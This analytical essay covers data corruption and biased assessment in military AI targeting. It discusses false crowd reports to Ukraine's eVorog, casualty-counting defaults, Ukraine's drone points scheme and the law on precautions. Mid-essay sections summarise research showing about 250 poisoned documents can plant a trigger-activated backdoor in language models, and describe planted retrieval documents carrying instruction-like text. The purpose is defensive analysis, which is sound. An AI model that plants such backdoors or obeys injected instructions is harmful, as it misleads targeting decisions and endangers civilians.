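Mass false reporting can do harm even if nobody believes any of it. If bots send 3,000 false reports a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to reject each one, the army loses 500 hours of work a day, equal to the eight-hour shifts of about 62 analysts. True reports go out of date while they wait in the same queue.

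Intelligence officers process the public's reports before the information enters Delta, the Ukrainian system that shows enemy forces on a digital map, according to the German Marshall Fund's *How the War Makes Ukraine Leap Forward in Digitalization*. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, runs a separate chatbot and says it compared the reports sent to it with drone and satellite data before passing them to artillery units. The SSU says these reports helped destroy hundreds of pieces of equipment, but outsiders cannot easily check this.

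In September 2022, residents of occupied Kherson used eVorog to report a warehouse holding Russian military vehicles, and a strike destroyed it the next day, according to The Economist. The timing suggests the reports helped, although the Ukrainian army may have had other intelligence.

The claimed volumes are large, but sources disagree on whether they count reports or people. The Economist gives more than 450,000 reports by December 2022, while the German Marshall Fund gives more than 433,000 users at about the same time. Ukrinform's *Ukrainians send 663,000 reports via chatbot to help Army* counts uses of the service, but Ukrinform's *Public intelligence*, from June 2025, describes a similar total of 674,000 as people. Either most users have reported only once, which would leave analysts no track record by which to judge them, or officials have confused reports with people. Traffic has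 dropped since the first year, to hundreds of reports a week by March 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainians actively helping Army via enemy spotting chatbot*.

These totals do not show how many reports were false, and Fedorov gave no figure when he said in 2025 that the Russians were trying to hamper the service.

### Five reports from one person

Suppose software adds a site to a target list once five accounts have reported the same vehicle there. If anyone can open an account without proving who they are, one person can meet the requirement alone by opening five accounts, or ten if the requirement is raised to ten.

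The same rule would reject most honest reports from a small village. If 20 villagers can see the vehicle and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, the required five reports will arrive only about 4% of the time. The army would still accept every false sighting from the man with five accounts.

Verifying reporters' identities makes planting reports harder, because someone who wants five false reports to look independent needs five real, traceable people. It also lets analysts build up a record for each person, which they cannot do for accounts that people use once and abandon.

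But logging in does not prove that a user saw anything. Druziuk reports that Slava Churpita, a bar owner in Kyiv, used the chatbot to pass on a neighbour's sighting of possible Russian drones and said it was second-hand. If the neighbour had asked five people to do this, the army would have received five reports from verified users, all based on one person's sighting. Verified users can also agree on a lie or report something under threat, and someone else may be using their phone.

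Requiring a login also loses some true reports. Druziuk describes villagers near Chernihiv who filmed advancing Russian troops but did not know how to use Telegram or a chatbot. A friend in Kyiv uploaded their videos to the earlier version. A strict rule against second-hand material would have excluded those videos.

Requiring a login does the least to screen out false reports when the report accuses a person. eVorog also accepts tips about alleged collaborators, and citizens sent more than 2,000 in July 2022, according to Ukrinform's *Enemy-spotting chatbot in Ukraine boasts over 344,000 reports*. Officials said they thoroughly verified each tip before forwarding it to the security service. A drone cannot confirm such an accusation as it could a reported tank, and an accuser who has logged in may still be acting on a private quarrel.

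### The danger to people who report

Civilians who report from occupied territory risk their lives. Under the laws of war, they can lose their protection from attack while taking an active part in hostilities, and The Economist says passing on tactical information counts as taking part. Torturing or murdering a captured informant remains illegal. Feldstein and Ford (2025), in *The Digital in War*, summarise Jack McDonald's argument that smartphones let any civilian pass on targeting data almost instantly, which may expose civilians to attack.

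Zarembo, Knodt and Kachel (2024), in *Smartphone resilience*, interviewed 12 Ukrainian civic activists. One said that under occupation the contents of their phone would most likely mean "a death sentence". Another, who had lived under occupation, left the phone with real data at home and carried a different one outside. The researchers also note that nobody outside the service knows how information entered in eVorog through Telegram is stored or later used.

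The chatbot advises users to delete the evidence from their phones. This protects them, but an analyst who doubts a report may then be unable to get the original video. Asking for another photograph could send the user back to a place that soldiers are watching. Where possible, the army should use its own drones to check further.

The Kyiv Independent investigated a different chatbot, run by the Yellow Ribbon resistance movement, which offered civilians under occupation tasks such as reporting Russian troop positions. The newspaper found that a Western-funded programme had supported the movement for more than three years despite credible reports that activists had been killed, tortured or imprisoned. Users did not have to read the safety instructions. The newspaper reported that Yellow Ribbon denied knowing of any such deaths or torture but promised in April 2026 to overhaul the chatbot.

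People can also report to the wrong side by mistake. The Poltava Regional State Administration (2025) said eVorog had six clones, and the Chuhuiv community's *The enemy is cloning government chatbots* warns that some fake chatbots can pass data to the enemy. Detector Media's *Eight fake chats copying the official "Main Intelligence Bot"* describes copies of a military intelligence chatbot that were aimed especially at people in occupied areas. A true report sent to a clone may expose the sender without reaching the Ukrainian army. Ukraine has a public tool, Botchecker, for checking whether a chatbot is genuine.

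### Poisoned training data

Earlier research on poisoning language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models would then be harder to poison because they train on more text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

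The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). They generally trained the larger models on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular phrase. Here, the phrase made the model produce gibberish.

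In these tests, 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, while 100 were not. The larger models' additional clean text did not dilute the effect, even though it reduced the 250 documents' share of the training text from 0.0035% for the smallest model to 0.00016% for the largest.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they poisoned the smaller datasets used to adapt a finished model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contained the trigger. Increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

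Random checks are a weak defence against a small number of poisoned documents. If a collection of 100 million documents contained 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one. To have a 95% chance, she would need to read about 1.2 million, and she would still have to recognise the poisoned document when she saw it.

Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours in text models, so their study does not show that 250 poisoned documents could make a targeting system choose the wrong building. More complex behaviours may need more poisoned data, and the figure of 250 does not carry over to vision models trained on labelled images.

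They also did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the safety training that developers normally add later. The earlier studies they cite do not settle this. One found that backdoors that make a model produce gibberish survived such training, but it tested only models with at most 7 billion parameters. Another found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but its researchers had not planted them during the initial training. In a separate experiment by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, though the rate depended on how they had planted it.

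An attacker also needs access to the data. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Data for adapting a model often comes from contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but Souly and colleagues say there has been less research on whether such infiltration is feasible. That question matters for military image labels, which also come largely from contractors.

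### Documents planted for retrieval

Some language models search a collection of documents before answering, a method called retrieval. A planted document can then affect an answer without changing the model, so the thresholds in the training experiments don't apply. The search has to find the document, and the model has to give it weight. One document may be enough if little else exists on the subject.

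If only three documents mention the farmhouse in the earlier example, one planted document would make up a quarter of what the model could find about it. The same planted document would hardly change the record on a city's main bridge, which might appear in 4,000 documents. Obscure places are therefore easier to lie about, and they are also the places an officer is least likely to know.

Copies could make the problem worse, since repetition swayed the models that Schuster and colleagues tested even when both copies came from the same user. Removing duplicates before they reach the model should help, but it would not catch differently worded documents by one person.

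A planted document can also contain text that the model mistakes for an instruction, such as an order to ignore other sources. Developers can limit the damage by not letting the model change databases or target lists, and by making it cite a document for each claim. An analyst can then open the document and see who wrote it, though a convincing fake will still appear to support the claim.

In *Anchoring Intelligence*, Krohley (2025) warns that AI can now mass-produce fake news articles and satellite images, and that military systems that use online material could base recommendations on these fakes. He wants soldiers and academics to supply more first-hand observations in a standard format. Direct observation would help, but a soldier who asks villagers what happened still depends on people with a stake in the answer.

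### Whether anyone has poisoned a military system

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker poisoned the training data or document collection of a fielded military AI system. Krohley calls data poisoning a growing concern in targeting but names no case. The false reports sent to Ukraine's earlier chatbot are the closest public example here, though Banik described a problem for the people verifying reports, not a corrupted model.

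The lack of a confirmed case of data poisoning is not strong evidence that it has never happened. A military that discovered poisoned data would have good reason to keep it secret, and a backdoor may go unnoticed until someone uses its trigger.

### Defences from intake to recovery

In an invented example, a public reporting service would receive 1,000 true and 500 false reports a week if it had no checks.

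#### Controlled intake

Suppose a service receives 1,000 true reports and 500 false ones, and that requiring a login would keep out 90% of the false reports but also discourage 20% of the honest witnesses. The service would then receive 800 true reports and 50 false ones. The false share would fall from 33% to about 6%, but the service would lose 200 true reports. The remaining false reports would come from verified people, so the login could not screen them out.

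For training data, controlled intake means accepting files only from identified labellers and checking that nobody has altered the files since. This does not stop a labeller who is working for the enemy. For retrieval, controlled intake means letting the model search only approved collections. That keeps out many fakes, but it can also exclude useful local sources. For example, a system that could not search the public web would not have found the Minab school's website.

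#### Separation of unverified material

Analysts should keep new reports in a separate store that the targeting software and the language model cannot search, and release each report only after matching it with evidence from another source. Provenance records let them keep copies and summaries of unreleased reports in that store too.

Suppose a third of the vehicles in the true reports drive away before anyone can check. Analysts confirm about 530 of the 800 true reports, and they wrongly confirm five of the 50 false ones. The army can't immediately use the other 270 or so true reports, but it can keep them as a record of where vehicles have been. Urgent warnings, such as a report of an approaching drone, may need a faster route that alerts people without adding a target.

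Matching evidence can still mislead, because a drone that confirms a parked truck does not confirm a deceiver's claim about who owns it.

#### Checks on sudden clusters

A sudden rise in reports about one place may come from an organised deception or from many people seeing the same thing. When a Russian convoy passed near Kherson in 2022, residents sent dozens of photos and videos taken from their windows. "Almost every apartment sent us a report," Fedorov said, according to AIN.Capital's *How Ukraine collects digital evidence of war crimes* (2022). Software that automatically deleted clusters of reports would have removed this well-documented sighting.

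Analysts should look at what the reports have in common. Videos of a real convoy should show it from different windows as it moves along the street. Identical wording or reused photographs are better reasons for suspicion than the number of reports.

If 10 of 200 clusters are planted, a check that flags 80% of planted clusters and 10% of genuine ones will flag 8 planted clusters and 19 genuine ones. Discarding every flagged cluster would remove more than twice as many genuine clusters as planted ones. The check also misses two planted clusters, and it will not detect a false report sent on its own or a few sent over several months.

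#### Held-out data of known origin

Developers can keep a set of images and documents that their own staff collected, labelled and stored separately from all outside contributions. They can then test each new version of a model on this set and investigate any unexpected change before release. For example, if a new version marks more ambulances as military vehicles, they can look for the recent data that caused the change.

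Testing a model on a trusted data set can miss a backdoor if the set does not contain the trigger. Models that Souly and colleagues adapted with poisoned data performed about as well on standard tests as models adapted without it. The trusted set could also be corrupted before it is secured. Gopinath and colleagues warn that problems at the source may become part of the training baseline and remain hard to detect once a system is running.

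Testing this way does not reject any true reports, but the data in the test set can no longer be used for training. An army that went further and trained only on data from its own staff would lose much more data, including most reports from places its staff cannot reach.

#### Rollback to a clean version

If the army finds poisoned data, it needs dated copies of the model, the database and the document collection so that it can restore a version from before the attack. It also needs to know when the first bad item arrived, because if it guesses a date that is too late, the restored version will still contain poisoned data.

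Rolling the data back six weeks in the example would remove about 3,200 confirmed true reports along with the planted ones. Staff can restore the true reports after checking where they came from, but until then the system may have outdated information about places where people have since taken shelter. The army should suspend recommendations that depend on reports from the missing six weeks.

After finding a planted document, staff may only need to delete it and withdraw every summary that used it. If the training data was poisoned, developers would have to return to an earlier model and retrain it on clean data. Neither fix changes what people remember, so an officer who read a false report last month of fighters at a farmhouse may still expect to find them there.

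## Assessing strike results when the assessors have a stake

An officer who expects fighters at a farmhouse because of a false report may later help write the post-strike assessment. He also has a stake in what it records if his superiors measure his unit by how many fighters it kills. Staff can then use the assessment to calculate how often the targeting software was right, grade the informant and label data for the next model.

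### How an assessment becomes a label

Suppose a strike destroys the farmhouse and kills three men whom nobody can identify. The table follows the record in this invented case.

| Step | Who assesses | What they record if evidence is missing | Who can reopen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | An analyst watching drone video | "Destroyed weapons store", copied from the target file | An analyst with later images or a report from the site |
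| Deaths | The strike unit | Three fighters | Investigators, if somebody reports a civilian death |
| Accuracy | The office that runs the software | A correct recommendation | The same office, if one of the entries above changes |
| Training | The developers | "Weapons store" for the building and "fighter" for the men | The developers, if they can trace the labels to the strike |

Even if nobody lies, each person fills gaps with information already in the file, so the targeting recommendation ends up being used as the evidence that it was correct.

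### When "enemy" is the default

*The Drone Papers*, leaked American military documents that The Intercept published in 2015, showed that the military labelled people it killed in strikes "enemy killed in action" even if they were not the intended targets. According to the outlet's anonymous source, a man kept that label unless evidence emerged after his death that he had not been a fighter. The documents are more than a decade old, so they are weak evidence of current practice.

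Suppose strikes kill 70 fighters and 30 civilians, and assessors record everyone killed as an enemy unless evidence shows otherwise. If such evidence surfaces for only 6 of the civilians, the record would show 94 enemies instead of 70. About a quarter of the people recorded as enemies (24 of 94) would be civilians.

In general, the recorded share of enemies is 1 − *cd*, where *c* is the true share of civilians among the dead and *d* is the share of civilian deaths that investigators discover. Very different campaigns can produce the same record:

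| Civilians among the dead | Civilian deaths discovered | Recorded share of enemies |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 100% | 94% |
| 12% | 50% | 94% |
| 30% | 20% | 94% |
| 60% | 10% | 94% |

If a military records the dead as enemies unless it finds that they were civilians, it can improve its recorded accuracy by investigating less. Suppose 30% of the dead are civilians. If investigators identify 10% of those civilians instead of 20%, the recorded share of enemies rises from 94% to 97%. A rise in recorded accuracy after the cuts to US Central Command's civilian-casualty team would therefore not be good evidence of better targeting.

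### Civilian deaths that reviewers dismissed

The discovery rate depends on how hard reviewers look. In 2021 The New York Times began publishing an investigation of the American-led air war against the Islamic State (ISIS). Its reporter Azmat Khan had obtained 1,311 military assessments of alleged civilian deaths through information requests and a lawsuit, and the newspaper's reporters visited more than 100 of the sites. *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), describes how they worked.

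Some claims failed because reviewers could not find the place. They dropped a report of about 30 deaths in Siha, a neighbourhood of Mosul, because they found nowhere with that name. The reporters quickly found it on Google Maps as "Sihah". Reviewers also dismissed reported deaths at Al-Bab Al-Gharbi after searching for two separate places, "Al-Bab" and "Al-Gharbi". Both claims failed because of errors in searching for place names, but the result was the same as if someone had investigated and found no civilian deaths.

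Reviewers also misread what they saw. In one assessment, they called opening a gate an ISIS tactic. They also noted that the video showed no women or children, but the military had filmed during the hottest hours of the day, when families would have been indoors. Christoph Koettl, another member of the team, said that some reviewers had the right skills and tools, but that staff changed every few months and lacked training and language skills.

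Khan and a sociologist had earlier surveyed 103 air strikes in part of northern Iraq. They concluded that one strike in five had killed a civilian, which Khan said was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed. The Pentagon's rate would then have been about one in 155. If the sampled area was typical, the official record included only about 3% of the strikes that killed civilians. Fighting may have been heavier there than elsewhere, which would make the true gap smaller.

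Outsiders can force a military to reopen a finding, but they need good evidence. An American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed ten civilians, including an aid worker whom analysts had seen loading a car. The Pentagon called it a "righteous strike" until the Times obtained security video from his workplace that showed him filling water canisters. Such video exists for few victims. In one Afghan village where Khan spent almost a month, nobody had death certificates, so she went from door to door.

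### Counting only fighters with names

Israel's counts of dead fighters in Gaza show how much the result depends on what is accepted as evidence. At the start of the war, the army relied on commanders to report how many "terrorists" they had killed, according to an Israeli security source cited in +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and The Guardian. By late 2024, the army's Southern Command estimated that about 17,000 militants were dead, but it had no list of names.

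Some evidence casts doubt on the commanders' reports. An intelligence source who had accompanied troops said, "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death." A battalion in Rafah reported killing about 100 terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two of the dead had been unarmed. Haaretz found that only 10 of 200 people the army had announced as dead terrorists could be verified as Hamas operatives, though some of the other 190 may have been fighters whom nobody could identify.

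Commanders also had a reason to report high numbers. The head of Unit 8200 circulated a daily "war dashboard" of militants killed as a measure of success. Itzhak Brik, a retired general and former military ombudsman, said measuring success by the number killed led soldiers to lie about the deaths.

Military intelligence keeps a different count, based on 47,653 named people it considers active in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In May 2025 it listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. A source said each death listed as certain had a specific piece of intelligence attached. Because the list names people, someone can reopen a finding by checking whether the man is alive, which isn't possible with an estimate of 17,000 unnamed people.

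Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The 8,900 named fighters equal 17% of that total, and the investigation counted the remaining 83% as civilians. Counting only the certain fighter deaths raises the civilian share to 86%.

That calculation reverses the default, because it treats everyone without a name in the database as a civilian. +972 Magazine acknowledges that the database leaves out operatives whom the army could not identify and people who fought without belonging to either group. If, hypothetically, 5,000 of the dead were such fighters, the civilian share would fall to 74%. But the health ministry may also have missed many deaths. If the true death toll were 70,000, the civilian share would be 80% with those 5,000 fighters included.

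The reporters obtained the totals but not the names or the intelligence behind them, and they could not verify the captured documents the list was based on. The Israeli military confirmed that the database exists, and its first response did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the military said the figures were "incorrect" and did not reflect the data in its systems, but did not provide other figures. A spokesperson did not immediately explain the change.

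The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported data from Acled, an organisation that tracks political violence, indicating that about 15 of every 16 Palestinians killed by the Israeli military between March and September 2025 were civilians. This outside count also found a high civilian share, but it cannot confirm the 83% because it covers a later period.

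### The Hamlet Evaluation System

Assessors can also have a stake in showing that a place is becoming safer. In January 1967 the United States began asking its district advisers in South Vietnam to rate every hamlet each month under the Hamlet Evaluation System. Grades ran from A, for fully pacified, down to E, with a separate category for hamlets under Viet Cong control. Advisers were supposed to improve the places they rated, so a bad grade could make it look as if they had failed.

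Pool, Fowler and colleagues tested this for the Army in *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). They interviewed advisers in 40 districts, while Vietnamese students separately questioned residents and officials in 106 hamlets. They found little sign that superiors judged advisers by the ratings they gave. Everyone they interviewed at provincial level denied it, and only one district adviser said his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. Ratings also did not rise steadily during an adviser's tour, as they might have if he had wanted to show progress.

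Those denials are not conclusive, since few officers would admit to inflating a report even if promised anonymity. But the ratings could be too optimistic for other reasons. In 7 of 28 districts, the advisers' average rating was more than one letter better than the researchers', and in only one was it more than one letter worse. None of the seven had a civilian adviser, although 9 of the 28 districts did. Six of the seven had a district adviser who did not speak Vietnamese. The sample is small, but it suggests that advisers overrated districts more out of ignorance than ambition.

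The advisers' ratings agreed more closely with interviews of hamlet chiefs than with interviews of ordinary residents. Their security scores had a correlation of 0.53 with scores based on the chiefs' interviews, while their overall scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with scores based on the residents' interviews. Advisers' and residents' ratings were within one letter of each other in 69% of hamlets, but chance alone would have produced 67%, which gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.06.

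Pool and colleagues still considered the system sound for tracking security trends. They advised the Army to judge advisers on candour and accuracy, not on progress, and warned that more pressure from above might sound like a demand for good news. Their interviewers visited no hamlets in the two worst categories because it was too dangerous, so the check left out the places where a wrong rating might have mattered most.

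The Army later replaced the advisers' letter grades with 169 questions and a computer program that used Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a score. The calculation required the probability of each answer in a safe hamlet and in a dangerous one, so the program's designers asked military officers for estimates. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2016) reports that the officers' probabilities varied widely and often did not add up to one. "There are no experts," the program's architect concluded. The designers discarded the most extreme answers and averaged the rest.

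The resulting score was one of the factors planners used to allocate air strikes. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just above and just below the points where the program rounded its scores. The hamlets were similar, but planners were more likely to bomb those just below. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised by 27 percentage points the chance that a hamlet had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad. The worse security then lowered the hamlet's next score, which made further bombing more likely.

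This loop can occur even when the assessor is honest. An adviser could accurately report that a hamlet had become more dangerous, and planners would then have a reason to bomb it again. To break the loop, planners would have had to compare bombed hamlets with similar ones that had not been bombed, as Dell and Querubin did more than 40 years later.

### Ukraine's points scheme

Under Ukraine's Army of Drones Bonus programme, also known as ePoints, drone units submit video of their strikes and earn points, which they exchange for drones and other equipment in an online marketplace. The current version began in August 2025 and gives points for hits confirmed in the Delta map system, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine's Brave1 Market*. The Ministry of Defence's *Over 500,000 drones ordered by the military through Brave1 Market* reports that more than 400 units have joined and ordered over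 500,000 drones.

#### The tariff and target choice

The current point values are classified, so published figures may be out of date. In August 2025 a tank was worth 8 points and a drone pilot 25, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, put an infantryman at 12 points that year. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that in autumn 2025 officials doubled the points for killing or seriously wounding a soldier, and that a drone pilot is now worth twice as much as an infantryman. UNN, a Ukrainian news agency, reported that the ministry has also added points for snipers, mobile fire groups and army aviation.

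The tariff is meant to influence which targets units choose. At the August 2025 values, a crew with one drone left would earn three times as much for a pilot as for a tank. That is useful if pilots are the greater threat, but a fixed price cannot reflect which target matters most in a particular situation. A crew might also neglect work that earns nothing.

The tariff's effect on the fighting is hard to judge. Ukrainian officials said drones killed or incapacitated more than 35,200 Russian troops in April 2026. The Washington Post attributes the high losses partly to Ukraine's decision to target soldiers and partly to Russia's costly infantry attacks. The head of Brave1, the agency behind the scheme, said officials had changed the points because Russia had pulled its equipment back and was sending small groups of infantry forward. Units would probably have attacked more infantry even under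 the old tariff.

#### Verification and credit

At least two videos are supposed to confirm each claim. In one case the Post describes, the attack drone filmed a soldier until impact, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body. The Post could not independently verify the brigade's videos.

The scheme pays nothing by default if a unit has no video. This is the opposite of recording every dead person as an enemy, and it leaves some real hits unrecorded. A crew that hits a vehicle in fog may earn nothing, while one with a spare drone to film the result gets paid. Units therefore have a reason to gather evidence, unlike a commander who can simply report a number.

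Two videos can confirm a hit without settling who should get the credit. One crew may stop a vehicle and another destroy it ten minutes later. Counting only the last hit gives crews a reason to wait for someone else to do the difficult part, while counting every hit gives them a reason to attack wrecks. Competition can make disputes over credit more likely. Censor.NET's *Exchange of e-points for drones*, for example, features a video of two pilots from one unit racing to attack Russian soldiers.

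#### The cases for and against

Supporters say the scheme sends equipment to the units that make the best use of it. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, says those units no longer need to raise money from the public and can "just prove results and get resupplied". It is also better to reward units for evidence than for unsupported claims. If Israel's early counts had required two videos of each death, commanders could not have reported five dead terrorists on their word alone.

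Video is better evidence that someone died than of who he was. The soldier in the Post's example threw his hands above his head and began to run before the picture cut out. The newspaper described this as panic. The laws of war protect a man who is trying to surrender, but a reviewer who only has to confirm a hit does not have to ask whether he was. The unit also has a stake in the answer and chooses which clips to submit.

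#### Whether the videos train AI

According to the website of the President of Ukraine, drones struck nearly 820,000 targets in one year, and the military recorded every strike, which helps it verify hits and run the points scheme. *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems, and other equipment* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, mentions a ministry team that also works on video verification and analytics. Neither statement is evidence that the videos train targeting models.

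Each clip in the collection comes with a confirmed label, so developers would be tempted to train models on it. The clips would mostly show people and vehicles that crews chose to attack, so a model would have few examples of the ordinary cars that pilots looked at and left alone. The mix would also change with the points awarded for each type of target, so doubling the points for infantry could change what the next model learned to find.

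### People whom nobody strikes

The missing cars are an example of selective labels, which occur when people learn the outcome only for the cases they acted on. Militaries assess the people they strike far more often than the people they leave alone, so even honest assessments can be misleading about the software's accuracy.

Suppose a system marks 100 people as fighters, and 60 of them are. Officers review the recommendations and reject 40, sparing 28 civilians and 12 fighters. Strikes kill the other 60 people, of whom 48 are fighters and 12 are civilians. If assessors identify every body correctly, they will record that 80% of the dead were fighters, although the software was right only 60% of the time, because the officers' review raised the share.

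Commanders who credit the software with the 80% may decide that the review is a waste of time. Without the review, civilians would make up 40% of the dead instead of 20%.

The 28 civilians whom the officers rejected as targets may never learn that they were under suspicion, and nobody clears them. Their files still contain whatever led the system to mark them, so it may mark them again next month for a less careful officer. The strike record also omits the fighters whom the system never marked. If there were 50 of them, the system found only 60 of 110 fighters, but the record would not show this.

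An experimenter would normally solve this problem by choosing cases at random. An army cannot strike people at random to find out who they were, but it can choose at random which rejected and unmarked people to investigate by other means. That requires watching people, most of whom are innocent, so the sample should be small and the investigators should delete what they collect once they have an answer.

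### Comparing the remedies

The earlier example, with 70 fighters and 30 civilians among 100 dead, makes it possible to compare four remedies.

Independent assessors have no stake in the result. They should come from outside the strike unit's chain of command and judge the evidence before they see the target file. Their independence removes a reason to exaggerate, but it does not add evidence. If the only video shows a collapsed roof, an independent analyst cannot see who was under it either.

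An "undetermined" category stops assessors from filling gaps with guesses. Suppose 100 people died, and there is good evidence that 40 were fighters and 6 were civilians. The other 54 are undetermined, so the civilian share is between 6% and 60%. That range is wide, but it includes the true share, 30%. Staff must not drop the undetermined cases and report that 40 of 46, or 87%, were fighters.

Outside casualty reports can reveal deaths that the military missed. Suppose strikes kill 30 civilians. The military knows about 6 of the deaths, and a group such as Airwars documents 15, including 3 of those 6. Analysts who don't know the total can still see that the group found half of the military's cases. If it also found half of the other deaths, they can double its count of 15 to estimate a total of about 30. Statisticians call this method capture–recapture.

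The method works only if the two lists are independent. If both mostly contain deaths in towns with good phone coverage, the lists will overlap more. With 5 shared cases instead of 3, the estimate would drop to 18. Outside sources can also have a stake and can mistake fighters for civilians, so the military should check their reports too. It should also search for every plausible spelling of a place name before dismissing a report.

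**Random re-investigation** measures how often the record is wrong. Suppose investigators randomly choose 20 of the 94 dead recorded as enemies, visit the sites and find that 5 were civilians. Applying that 25% to all 94 and adding the 6 recorded civilian deaths gives about 30. The sample is small, so the plausible range is about 17 to 50, but even 17 is nearly three times the 6 recorded.

The sample has to be random because complaints come mainly from places where survivors can reach someone who will listen. As with an audit of labels, the estimate will be too low if the investigators miss some mistakes. Visits are slow and sometimes impossible while fighting continues, so the military should keep the coordinates, the video and the original target file until investigators can go.

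Random re-investigation is the best of the four for estimating a system's accuracy, because it does not depend on who complains. Outside reports are faster and can cover places that investigators cannot reach. Either is useful only if the people who reopen a case can change the official finding, and if someone then updates the informant's grade, the software's accuracy figures and the training labels from the strike to match.

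## Reviewing an AI recommendation before a strike

Reviewing a recommendation before the attack can save people from being killed in a mistaken strike, while a post-strike assessment can only correct the file. The law requires someone to check the target before an attack. How much this check achieves depends on how much time the reviewer has and whether she sees evidence that could prove the recommendation wrong.

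### What the law requires

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Wolf thinks the rule is probably also customary law, which binds even states that have not ratified the Protocol, such as the United States.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so an army may consider the burden of a check. Wolf would compare the civilians it saves with the harm it does to the operation. On a list of 1,000 entries, a check that halves the error rate removes 100 mistakes if 20% of the entries are wrong, but only five if 1% are wrong. The law could therefore require the check in the first case but not in the second. An army that has never measured its error rate cannot make this comparison, and Wolf lists measuring it first among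 the possible precautions.

If the army remains unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 of the Protocol requires it to treat them as one. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. This presumption applies to the farmhouse in the earlier example because it is a home, but a reviewer who sees only "weapons store" in the file would not know that it is one.

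### How much certainty is enough

The treaty gives no percentage, and governments have disagreed about how much doubt triggers the presumption. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. The Pentagon once denied in its law of war manual that customary law contained such a presumption. It dropped that position in a July 2023 revision and told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. In 2003, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, a UN tribunal held that an attacker may target a person only if it is reasonable, on the information available, to believe that he is a combatant.

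These standards can lead to different decisions about the same man. In the earlier district example, accusations from two independent informants gave a 57% chance that a man was a fighter. An officer who only has to find that he is more likely than not a fighter could approve the attack, but one who regards the 43% chance that he is not a fighter as substantial doubt would have to refuse. Wolf accepts that software working from indirect signs can never provide certainty, and he treats choosing a sufficient probability as a precaution. Whoever sets the software's threshold therefore decides part of the legal question before the review begins.

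The same level of certainty also allows more mistakes as the number of attacks grows. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) imagines human staff who find 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. If 10% of the targets each found were mistakes, the staff would make 10 mistakes a year and the system about 1,800. Shereshevsky's own concern is that destruction could increase even without mistakes. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have left many alone partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all.

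### Whether the duty covers data and design

Article 57 applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". That clearly includes the officer who approves a strike, but not obviously a contractor who labelled photographs three years earlier. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty extends to data and design or whether a careful final review is enough.

According to Wolf, Israel has argued that critics should consider the whole targeting process, in which people verify targets as they would without AI. In a statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon says that the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of an AI tool. This makes it harder for an officer to blame a program for a bad decision. The chain of command also includes the people who choose the program and its settings, so the statement doesn't rule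 out a duty to check both.

Wolf argues that the duty applies at every stage where an army can reduce the risk of attacking civilians by mistake. It would cover the choice of software, features and threshold as well as the final approval. He reasons that carelessness at one stage can cancel out care at another. In one of his examples, an army correctly establishes that a factory is a military objective, but its pilots fly too high to distinguish it from similar civilian factories. He also quotes the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which said that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating information about targets, work that starts long before any particular attack.

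Bo (2026), in *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, says targeting platforms let planners choose datasets and flag old data. She argues that if investigators confirm that planners gave the software outdated information, the failure to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions. She distinguishes this from a war crime, which also requires proof of a guilty state of mind.

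Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software used to identify and nominate targets can limit human involvement in legally significant decisions, even if a person gives the final approval. Blanchard and Bruun likewise warn that the reviewer may come to approve recommendations passively.

Suppose a list of 1,000 targets contains 100 mistakes and a reviewer catches 70% of them, leaving 30. If better data had halved the mistakes to 50, the same reviewer would have left 15. Without better data, she would have to catch 85% of the mistakes to leave only 15, which may be impossible if her file doesn't show some of them.

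Wolf's interpretation fits the purpose of the rule better, because a final reviewer cannot correct a bad label or a missing note that she doesn't know about. It does not require every data check, since an army only has to do what is feasible at each stage. No court seems to have decided the question for an AI system.

### US policy on human judgment

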